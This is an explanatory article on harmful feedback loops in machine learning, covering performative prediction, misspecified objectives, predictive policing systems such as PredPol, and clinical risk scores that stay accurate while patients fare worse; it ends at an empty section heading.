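# Harmful feedback loops in machine learning systems that meet their specified objectives

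## What a feedback loop is, and how a system can hit its target and still do harm

In machine learning, a feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs change its environment and the changed environment supplies the system's later inputs, training data or rewards. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation service at the end of a concert. The service predicts the fastest route, many drivers take it, and the road fills until it is no longer the fastest. The next traffic readings record a jam that the service helped to cause. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) points to the same pattern in crime prediction, recommendations and stock price forecasts.

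A loop of this kind can harm people even when the system meets its makers' objective, as they chose to measure it. This can happen without any component malfunctioning or anyone intending the harm.

### Training, deployment and retraining

In training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model scores well on past data. The objective is the measurable target that the score reflects, such as prediction accuracy, clicks or profit. Engineers then deploy the model, which means using it on new cases. Because the world changes and models become outdated, engineers usually retrain the model on newer data, which may include data that its own outputs shaped.

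Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction* that the usual theory of this process treats the source of the data as fixed, whatever the model predicts. This assumption is harmless for a model that sorts photographs of galaxies, because its predictions don't affect the galaxies. It fails in at least two ways for a model that scores loan applicants. A high risk score leads to a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The score also determines who gets a loan, and Fybish and Susnjak (2025) note in *When Predictions Shape Reality* that the lender's later data may then cover only the loans it approved.

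Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this effect auto-induced distribution shift in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A distribution describes how often each kind of case turns up in the data, and an auto-induced shift is a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour. Krueger and colleagues stress that such shifts can be good or bad, and that designers sometimes want them.

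### Performative prediction and the stable point

Performative prediction is the theory of prediction problems in which deploying a model changes the data used to evaluate it. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that does something by being spoken, such as "I promise". Perdomo and colleagues set out the theory in 2020. In their framework, deploying a model with parameters θ produces data from a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model, whereas ordinary machine learning uses a single distribution D for every model.

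In retraining, engineers deploy a model, collect the data it produces, find the model that best fits those data, deploy that one, and start again. A stable point is a model that best fits the data it produces itself, so retraining leaves it unchanged. The simplest version of the theory assumes that the data depend only on the currently deployed model, not on earlier ones. This assumption does not hold for real populations, and later work relaxes it.

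A model at a stable point is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because these data give no reason to doubt the model. Another model might do far better on the data it would produce, but nobody has collected those data. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn that stable models can be far from optimal when each model is scored on the data it produces. Checking for stability takes only data from the model now in use, but checking for optimality requires knowing how the world would have responded to all the alternatives.

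### A forecast that makes itself true

Suppose a bank forecasts how many of every thousand borrowers will default, and charges more interest when the forecast is higher. With no forecast, 10 in a thousand default. A forecast of θ moves the average to 10 + 0.5θ. (The figures are invented, but Perdomo and colleagues use an example of the same form in one of their proofs.)

The bank first trains on data from before deployment, so it forecasts 10. Acting on that forecast raises defaults to 15. The single forecast that minimises squared error is the average of the latest data, so retraining with that objective gives 15. Acting on the new forecast raises defaults to 17.5, which becomes the next forecast, and so on. The table also shows the results with 1.2 in place of 0.5.

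| Deployment | Forecast (0.5) | Defaults that follow | Error | Forecast (1.2) | Defaults that follow | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 22 | 36.4 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 | 36.4 | 53.68 | 17.28 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.375 | 0.625 | 53.68 | 74.42 | 20.74 |

With a coefficient of 0.5, each retraining halves the forecast's distance from 20, the stable point where θ = 10 + 0.5θ. At that point the forecast is correct on average, since the bank predicts 20 defaults and gets 20. The prediction is self-fulfilling, meaning that acting on it helps bring about the outcome it predicted. Twice as many borrowers default as would have without a forecast.

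A bank that understood the loop perfectly but cared only about error would still end up with a forecast of 20, because a forecast θ, once in use, misses the average by 10 − 0.5θ, which is zero only at θ = 20. In this example, the stable model is therefore also the optimal one. The bank also could not see the damage in its current records, because they no longer include any borrowers who faced no forecast.

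With a coefficient of 1.2, the forecast keeps growing. It passes 320 defaults in a thousand after ten retrainings, and only the size of the loan book would stop it. The equation θ = 10 + 1.2θ has a solution, −50, but the number of defaults can't be negative, and retraining moves the forecast away from that value. Retraining settles only when the model's effect on the world is weak enough. The runaway version is easier to catch because its error grows at every step and somebody will presumably ask why, whereas the version that settles looks like a model that is improving.

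### Why predictive error does not measure harm

Nothing in the left half of the table depends on the outcome being bad. If the same numbers counted trainees who find work, on a scheme that attracts more employers when its forecasts are high, the forecasts and errors would be identical but the doubling would be a gain. Error measures the distance between prediction and outcome, not whether anybody wanted the outcome.

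A system's success can even be recorded as an error. Krueger and colleagues describe a system that alerts drivers to imminent collisions. If the system works, the driver brakes and the predicted crash never happens. This is also a feedback loop, since the system changes its own data, but it is benign because the change serves the system's purpose. A naive scoring method would nonetheless record a false alarm, and a model retrained on such records without a note of the warnings might learn that the situations had been safe.

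Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that when forecasts influence outcomes but not the features the forecasts are based on, a learner can always efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average, however erratically people respond. The paper also gives an example in which such forecasts are nearly worthless. An event becomes one percentage point more likely than the forecast when the forecast is 50 per cent or below, and one point less likely when it is above 50. A forecaster who picks at random between 50 per cent and slightly more than 50 can match outcomes on average as closely as anyone likes. But the event remains close to a coin toss, so the squared error is about 0.25, the worst available in this setting.

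Forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent do much better. Forecasting 0 per cent causes the event to happen in only 1 per cent of cases, while forecasting 100 per cent causes it to happen in 99 per cent, so both have an average squared error of 0.01. If the event is a loan default, the second forecast leads to 98 more defaults per hundred borrowers than the first, even though the two are equally accurate.

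Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say that a model whose predictions affect outcomes can predict well in two ways. It can fit current conditions, which they call learning, or it can push the data towards conditions in which its error is lower, which they call steering. For example, the bank's forecast of 20 defaults is off by 5 when scored on data gathered under the forecast of 10, when 15 borrowers defaulted. Once the bank deploys the forecast of 20, 20 borrowers default and the error falls to zero, entirely because of the five additional defaults.

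An obvious remedy is to write the desired outcome into the objective. Perdomo notes that the mathematics allows this, because the score can reward good outcomes instead of outcomes that match the predictions. This requires someone to know which outcomes are good and to measure them.

### Objectives that leave something out

When an objective leaves out even part of what people value, stronger optimisation can produce worse results than weaker optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, illustrate this with a content recommender whose designers care about four things: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are finite, so the squares of the four amounts may add up to no more than 100. The designers put only revenue and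 engagement quality into the objective, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being is harder still. Suppose the system starts with 2 units of each measured item and about 6.8 of each unmeasured one, a total of 17.6. Optimisation shifts resources towards the measured pair, and at 5 units of everything the total reaches 20. The system keeps shifting resources because its objective is still rising. When diversity and well-being reach zero, the measured items are at about 7.1 each and the objective is at its maximum, but the total has fallen to 14.1.

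Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the fall is inevitable for any objective that omits something, provided two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which is roughly what happens when more of each good thing becomes less valuable or harder to obtain. Second, at least one omitted item must be able to drop low enough to do serious damage. The theorem applies to optimisation carried to its limit with an objective that nobody revises, and real systems may stop well short of that. In the same model, the fall can be avoided by, for example, updating the objective regularly or preventing the system from disturbing what the objective omits. The model includes no retraining, and the fall doesn't require a feedback loop, but a loop matters because each round of retraining can automatically take another step in the same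 direction.

### Failures that look similar

Data also drift for reasons unrelated to the system. In another example from Krueger and colleagues, a crash predictor trained in summer is later used on snowy winter roads. The two kinds of drift can look alike in the records. A rise in defaults from 10 to 15 might come from the bank's own interest rates or from a recession, and only a comparison with borrowers whom the model did not affect would separate the two causes. Retraining is the standard response to drift from outside, but when the system caused the shift, retraining continues the feedback loop.

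Exploiting a bug in the scoring is a separate problem. If the bank's test program skipped every loan with a missing field, and training favoured a model that did badly on those loans, the reported score would be wrong and correcting the program would fix the problem. In the forecast example, the score is right. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make a similar distinction between reward hacking, where optimisation exploits loopholes in how the reward is specified, and side effects, where designers leave out something that turns out to matter. Most harmful feedback loops are side effects in this sense.

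Misuse is different again because it requires a person who means to harm or cheat. A lender might knowingly use risk scores to drive away customers it dislikes. Applicants may also rearrange their finances to raise their scores, and this gaming can create its own feedback loop. Such gaming is an example of Goodhart's law, the maxim from economics that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that performative prediction covers more than such gaming. The drivers leaving the concert, for example, follow sensible advice without manipulating anything, and the advice becomes bad because they follow it.

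### Origins

The idea is older than machine learning. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a fictional bank that is solvent until a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money, which ruins it. Merton defined such a prophecy as beginning with "a false definition of the situation" that prompts behaviour which makes it true. He thought the worst result was the "reign of error" that follows, because the prophet can cite events as proof of having been right all along.

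Merton's serious application of the idea was to race. White trade unionists in the United States excluded Black workers as strikebreakers, which left many of those workers with few other jobs, and the unionists then took the resulting strikebreaking as evidence for exclusion. Merton blamed the exclusion because Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from the industries whose unions had admitted Black members. In a footnote, he also mentioned the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that defeats itself. The bank's forecaster departs from his definition because a loop can start without a falsehood, and its first forecast, 10, correctly measured the world before deployment.

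Economists also worried about this mechanism. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because a published forecast changes what it forecasts. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that if outcomes respond to forecasts without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will still come true after it is published. That forecast is an early form of the stable point.

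*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, draws on experience at Google to list maintenance problems that build up in working systems, including two kinds of feedback loop. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. Engineers can weaken such a loop by randomising some of the system's choices or by preventing the model from influencing part of the data. In a hidden loop, separate systems influence each other through their effects on the world. For example, if one program chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews beside them, a change to either alters what users click on in both. The systems can also have different owners. Sculley and colleagues imagine stock-prediction models at two investment companies, where a bug in one model changes the trades from which the other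 learns. They warn that both kinds of loop are harder to detect when they work gradually, as they may when engineers update their models infrequently.

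## Predictive policing and the crime records it generates

Predictive policing uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, or who will be involved, so that police can act in advance. The best-known product was PredPol, from an American company of the same name founded in 2012. It forecast where crime would happen, and police departments sent officers to the small areas it ranked highest. This is a direct loop as Sculley and colleagues define it, because officers on patrol notice offences that would otherwise go unrecorded, and the next forecast uses the new records.

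### How PredPol forecasts crime

PredPol divides a city into boxes about 150 metres (500 feet) on a side and estimates a crime rate for each box and each shift. Its method, which Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) describe in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, comes from seismology. An earthquake makes further quakes nearby more likely for a while, and a burglary has a similar effect because burglars often return to the same area. The predicted rate in box n at time t is

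λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μₙ, is the box's background rate, which the software estimates from about a year of records. The sum runs over past incidents in the box, which happened at times tᵢ. Each incident immediately adds θω to the rate, and this increase fades at a speed set by ω. With invented values of θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1 per day, one burglary raises the forecast by 0.02 incidents a day, and about half of that increase is gone after a week.

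PredPol's formula has no term for unrecorded crime, so it predicts where police will record incidents rather than where crime will happen. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) make this point in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They distinguish discovered incidents, which officers observe on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents bring to the police. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the software sends officers.

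According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses supply around 80 per cent of crime reports, and police on the scene supply about 6 per cent. Drug possession is an exception because it has no victim to call the police.

### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues model the loop with one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded incident, red for area A and black for area B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer sees an incident there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. At this stage the model leaves out residents' reports and assumes an unbiased officer, who finds crime in each area at its true rate. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

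Suppose first that the two areas have equal crime rates. The share of patrols going to A eventually settles at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution, whose two parameters are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If it starts with many, the share settles close to the historical split. Two areas of Oakland, California, that the paper uses as an example had 609 and 379 past incidents on record. If their crime rates were in fact identical, an urn that started with those numbers would keep sending about 62 per cent of patrols to the first area. Later observations wouldn't correct the error, because each area's share of newly recorded incidents would match its share of patrols, whatever the split.

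Now suppose that a visit to A has a 10 per cent chance of finding an incident and a visit to B an 11 per cent chance. A's true share of crime is 10/21, or 47.6 per cent. If the urn starts evenly divided, the officer visits both areas equally and 47.6 per cent of the new balls are red, which matches A's true share. But once red balls make up 47.6 per cent of the urn, A gets only 47.6 per cent of the visits, and its share of new balls drops to 45.2 per cent. New balls always contain a smaller proportion of red than the urn does, so A's share keeps falling until all patrols go to B. The forecast is then perfect by its own measure, because the officer visits only B and so discovers every incident there.

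That outcome is a mathematical limit, and the urn approaches it very slowly when the rates are this close. If each area starts with 100 balls, A still has roughly 30 per cent of the balls when B has collected a million. The urn approaches the limit faster when the rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with estimates of daily drug use in the two Oakland areas, 3.69 and 2.82 incidents, and removed old balls at random to imitate PredPol's limited memory. The busier area should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but its share converged on 100 per cent over 1,000 simulated days.

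### Adding residents' reports

Reports from residents arrive whether or not an officer is present, so they pull the urn back towards the truth. Ensign and colleagues give discovered incidents a weight w_d and reported incidents a weight w_r, with the two adding up to 1. If d and r are the rates of discovery and reporting in each area, A's long-run share of patrols is

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ], where κ = w_r(r_A + r_B) / (w_d(d_B − d_A))

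Here λ is A's share of all reported incidents, which the model assumes equals A's true share of crime. The quantity κ measures the steadying effect of the reports relative to the difference in discoveries that drives the loop.

For rates of 10 and 11 per cent and equal weights, κ = (0.5 × 0.21)/(0.5 × 0.01) = 21. The formula gives 11 − √(121 − 10), or 0.464, so A gets about 46 per cent of patrols instead of 47.6. If discovered incidents carry 95 per cent of the weight, κ falls to 1.105 and A gets 29 per cent. Repeating the calculation with other weights shows how abruptly the distortion sets in.

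| Weight of discovered incidents | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 47.6% |
| 6% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 80% | 43.0% |
| 95% | 29.0% |
| 99% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 0% |

If the weights match the sources of ordinary crime reports, with about 6 per cent coming from police on the scene, the loop has little effect at these rates. It has a large effect for offences that are found mostly by officers. The table rests on the optimistic assumption that residents' reports track crime exactly and that patrols don't affect them.

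### Filtering the records

Ensign and colleagues' correction discards some discovered incidents before they reach the model. After the officer finds an incident, the algorithm draws a second ball from the urn. It records the incident, adding a new ball, only if the second ball differs in colour from the first. An incident in an area that gets 90 per cent of the patrols therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being discarded.

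Suppose A gets 90 per cent of the patrols over 1,000 days. The 900 visits to A turn up 90 incidents and the 100 visits to B turn up 11, so A appears from the raw records to have about eight times as much crime. The filter keeps a tenth of A's incidents, which is 9, and nine-tenths of B's, which is 9.9, and this matches the true ratio of 10 to 11. The same holds for any split of patrols. If p is A's share, new red balls for A arrive at a rate of p × 0.10 × (1 − p) and new black balls for B at (1 − p) × 0.11 × p, so the common factor p(1 − p) cancels out of the ratio. Survey statisticians do much the same when they give less weight to people they were more likely to interview. Residents' reports need no such filter because they don't depend on the day's patrol.

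A department could apply the filter without access to the software's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's published algorithm with Oakland data, simulating a year of patrols 300 times. Without the filter, the split of patrols varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right value. With it, the split fluctuated around the right value, though still noisily. The filter depends on officers discovering crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search people more aggressively in A, it corrects for the extra visits but not for the extra searching. Both areas must also keep receiving some patrols, because the filter cannot account for incidents in a place that officers never visit.

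### The Oakland simulation

The urn model followed an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), they wanted to compare police records with the crime that had actually taken place, which is normally impossible because nobody has a complete list. They chose drug offences because a national health survey collects data on drug use, and they estimated use across Oakland by combining the survey's 2011 results with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income districts had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

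Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and noted which places it would have flagged. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same for both groups. Because the simulated patrols did not change the records, this part of the study shows a model reproducing skewed records without any feedback.

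They added the loop by assuming that officers would record 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and by feeding the extra incidents into later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted places grew wider than in the run without feedback. Because the 20 per cent figure was assumed, the result shows what would happen if patrols uncovered more crime but doesn't measure how much more they uncover in practice.

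PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crime. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, explained in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that drug offences "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". He thus answered the criticism of the product but conceded that police choices can skew crime records, which is the mechanism behind the feedback loop. Lum responded in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the argument was not specific to PredPol or to drugs, and that the feedback result would hold even if the drug-use estimates were wrong.

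### The Los Angeles trial

The main field evidence on the other side is *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which reanalysed a trial run in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes drawn up by either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, chosen at random. The maps looked alike, and the officers didn't know there were two kinds. Both kinds targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

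The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ detectably between the two kinds of day (p = 0.70). Total arrests in the divisions did not rise either. Arrests inside the predicted boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but more crime occurred there, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and could not tell whether arrests were biased under both methods.

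The trial is good evidence that, for these offences, switching from analysts to the algorithm did not quickly change who was arrested, but it is poor evidence about the feedback loop, which carries the effects of one day's patrols into later days' records. The trial alternated between the two methods in the same divisions, so records from both kinds of day accumulated together, and any skew that built up could have affected the analysts' maps as well as the algorithm's. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) object in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial did not examine where patrols would concentrate after long use.

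The Oakland and Los Angeles results are compatible because the Oakland results concern offences that officers go looking for, while the Los Angeles results concern offences that victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues themselves say pessimism may be warranted if a system forecasts discretionary offences or arrests.

### Which way the loop turns

Patrols can also deter crime, so a forecast can reduce the records that would have confirmed it. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) measured both effects in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added burglary of homes and businesses to the offences used to produce its daytime maps. The software kept calculating boxes based on the original offences but did not show them to officers, so the study could compare places of similar risk with and without the extra patrols. Being on the map reduced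 serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes. Reported traffic incidents seemed to increase, though the evidence was weaker.

The effect of a forecast therefore depends on the offence. Burglary forecasts can be partly self-defeating, like the collision warnings in the previous section, while forecasts of offences that officers discover tend to be self-fulfilling. Jabri also found that patrols widened the gap between Black and white arrest rates. For serious violent crime, the gap widened mainly because fewer white people were arrested. The Los Angeles trial could have missed such an effect because it compared two ways of choosing which boxes to patrol, rather than boxes with and without patrols.

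How much patrols add to crime records also depends on what officers do when they arrive. In a trial in Pittsburgh, 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots led to only four arrests, while serious violent crime in the hot spots fell by a quarter or more. Patrols like these add almost no arrests to the records.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared PredPol's method with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Both developed feedback loops. PredPol was fairer and more accurate over the period, but its bias grew faster, so its advantage might not last. In some simulations, the excess patrols went to White neighbourhoods. Such a loop amplifies whatever imbalance the records contain, and it can arise whether police choose patrol locations with an algorithm or a pin map.

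### Why victims' reports do not cure the problem

Training only on crimes that victims report might prevent the runaway feedback that police-discovered incidents can cause. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested this in a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. A survey of about 10,000 residents provided the share of people in each of 19 districts who had been victims of crime and the share of victims who had told the police. That second share ranged from 13 to 33 per cent across districts. The researchers generated artificial crimes to match these rates, deleted the unreported ones, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model picked the 50 one-square-kilometre cells with the highest predicted crime.

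Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate in the city but the lowest reporting rate, and the model predicted 20.4 per cent of its true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28 per cent of victims went to the police, the model predicted 126.1 per cent of the true number. A cell in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy before the model would select it. People in places like Usaquén would lose police protection, while Kennedy would get more patrols than its crime justified.

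Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district close to the true number, but often put them in the wrong cells. The correction multiplies every cell in a district by the same factor, so it can't show which cells lost the most reports. Finding that out would require a separate survey in each of hundreds of small areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) presents a more recent method that flags areas whose reporting looks unusual compared with similar areas, but it does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

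The Bogotá simulation involved no patrols, so its errors arose without feedback. Real patrols could add feedback. Residents who see the police as just and legitimate are more willing to report crime, according to research reviewed in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025). Heavy-handed patrols might therefore reduce reports from the places they cover, which would lower the forecast there even if crime did not fall. Poor or Black neighbourhoods in the United States do not necessarily report least. Akpinar and colleagues cite research that found the highest reporting rates for assaults in which both victim and offender were Black.

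### What became of PredPol

Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after the police department's inspector general found too little data to show whether it reduced crime. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. That year journalists obtained millions of its real forecasts from an unprotected server, which allowed a check that Lum and Isaac's simulation could not provide. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that, across 38 jurisdictions, the software disproportionately sent officers to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. In the 11 departments that shared arrest data, however, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had forecast a crime that day. Either officers often ignored the forecasts or their visits produced few extra arrests, and either way the feedback loop through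 arrests would have been weak.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, from 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a later reported crime of the predicted type in the predicted place and shift, a hit rate below half a per cent. For burglary the rate was 0.1 per cent. The hit rate was bound to be low, because the software issued 80 forecasts a day in a city that recorded only 336 relevant crimes in about ten months. Even if each of those crimes had matched exactly one forecast, the rate would have been 1.4 per cent. A more telling result is that the forecasts anticipated only 34 of the 336 crimes. Plainfield's police said they had never used the software to direct patrols, so the test measured forecasting with almost no feedback and can't show how a feedback loop would have changed the results.

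Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a police technology company that already owned a rival forecasting product called HunchLab, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the crime prediction code.

### Use and regulation in 2025 and 2026

Standalone prediction products have become much less common in the United States, according to the R Street Institute's July 2026 overview, *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. Forecasting continues as part of larger packages that combine patrol management, cameras and other data. The overview is more favourable to risk terrain modelling, which forecasts from features of a place such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant properties. Patrols don't change where liquor stores are, so this method should be less exposed to feedback, although its developers still need crime records to learn which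 features matter. It can also suggest responses other than patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, for example, many assaults happened in vacant lots, and local groups turned some of them into well-lit green spaces.

Predictive policing now targets vehicles as well as places. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme that searches licence-plate records for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags vehicles for officers to stop. Journalists revealed the programme in 2025.

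The law has mostly focused on predictions about people. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that forecast criminal behaviour by profiling individuals, but the ban does not cover software that only ranks squares on a map. The United States has no equivalent national ban, though in 2024 some members of Congress urged the Justice Department to halt grants for predictive tools until recipients could show they would not use them in discriminatory ways. In 2020 Santa Cruz, California, PredPol's home city, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. In Britain, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced in November an independent watchdog for police use of "current and future technologies", a remit wide enough to include crime forecasts. Three weeks later Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened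 an inquiry into whether new police technologies deliver their intended benefits.

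## Clinical risk scores that stay accurate while patients do worse

Doctors also act on forecasts, and their actions affect the outcomes that are later recorded. These forecasts often come from an outcome prediction model, a statistical model that estimates a patient's chance of an outcome such as having a heart attack or surviving six more months. Hospitals may set a treatment threshold based on the forecast. For example, doctors might prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to anyone whose predicted risk of a heart attack exceeds a set level. When a treatment is scarce or hard on the patient, they may instead reserve it for people with a good predicted outcome. In small cell lung cancer, doctors use prognostic scores this way to avoid treatment they expect to be futile.

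Researchers usually judge these models by their discrimination, which is how well the models separate patients who have the outcome from those who don't. The standard measure is the AUC (area under the curve). When the outcome is death, the AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

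A model is calibrated if its percentages match what happens to patients. Of those it gives a 70 per cent chance of survival, about 70 in 100 survive. Halving every forecast would ruin a model's calibration but leave its AUC unchanged. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) write that researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination. They also prove that a model can harm patients while its AUC rises.

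### The radiotherapy example

In one example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise using less of it. The centre decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they get worse forecasts and lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withdrawing it from the patients who benefit most.

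The numbers below are invented, with 100 patients in each group. Radiotherapy does not affect survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, but raises it from 30 to 50 per cent for those with fast-growing ones.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow-tumour survivors | Fast-tumour survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (before the model) | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Slow tumours only (the model's rule) | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |
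| Fast tumours only | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |

Before deployment there are 120 survivors and 80 deaths, which makes 9,600 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. In 3,500 pairs the survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 4,600 both had the same kind of tumour, so each pair counts as half. The AUC is (3,500 + 2,300)/9,600, or 0.604. After deployment twenty more patients die, and the same calculation gives 0.70. The AUC rises because the additional deaths are in the group the model had already ranked lower.

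Treating only the fast-growing tumours would have spared 100 patients the side effects without causing any more deaths. A centre that chose between the two rules by AUC would pick the harmful rule.

### When a change in AUC signals harm

The theorem behind the example assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth, and that the mix of patients stays the same. It also assumes that doctors previously treated everybody or nobody and now treat only the group with the higher predicted probability of the outcome, so only one group's treatment changes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that under these assumptions, if the treatment doesn't lower the probability of the predicted outcome in either group, the AUC will stay the same or rise. This holds however accurate the model was on past data. They call such a model self-fulfilling.

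A rise in the AUC can accompany better or worse patient outcomes, depending on the earlier treatment policy. If doctors used to treat everyone, the group with lower predicted survival loses a useful treatment and does worse. If they used to treat nobody, the group with higher predicted survival gains a useful treatment and does better. In both cases, the gap between the groups widens, which raises the AUC.

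| Predicted outcome | Treated under the model | Treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, such as survival | High predicted survival | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good, such as survival | High predicted survival | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | High predicted risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | High predicted risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

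The last row covers most preventive medicine. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks, and a new drug for the high-risk group cuts its heart attacks to 15. The model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. If a hospital dropped the model because its AUC fell, 15 more of these patients would have heart attacks.

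Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran calculations for a range of plausible treatment effects. Some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC, even without extreme effects or large differences in how the two groups responded to treatment.

### What calibration can reveal

A calibration check would have exposed the problem in the radiotherapy example, since the model forecasts 50 per cent survival for fast tumours and only 30 per cent of those patients survive. The second theorem generalises this. The change in a group's outcome rate equals the change in the proportion treated multiplied by the effect of treatment, which for the fast tumours is (0 − 1) × 0.20 = −0.20. A model that was calibrated before deployment stays calibrated only if this product is zero for every group, which means that either the proportion treated stays the same or the treatment has no effect on the outcome.

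A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment can still be useful for treatment decisions when a treatment has harms that the model doesn't predict. For example, giving radiotherapy only to patients with fast tumours would leave survival and calibration unchanged, but 100 people would avoid the side effects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that such a model is useless for these decisions. The theorem shows only that the model has not changed the outcome it predicts.

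A calibration gap is a before-and-after comparison, so sicker patients or a change elsewhere in their care could produce the same gap. Retraining also removes the gap. Once engineers refit the model to the new records, it predicts 30 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which matches the new outcomes. The model is then stable, and later checks of its AUC or calibration would not show that half of such patients used to survive.

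The theorems assume a much simpler setting than a hospital. Real models often combine dozens of features into a continuous score, and doctors rarely treated everybody or nobody before the model was deployed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work, and they recommend their table only for reviewing models that hospitals have already deployed without proper testing. These limits matter less for the main claim, which requires only a counterexample. If a harmful model's AUC can rise in the simplest setting, a steady AUC is not enough to establish safety in a more complicated one.

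### Self-fulfilling forecasts in intensive care

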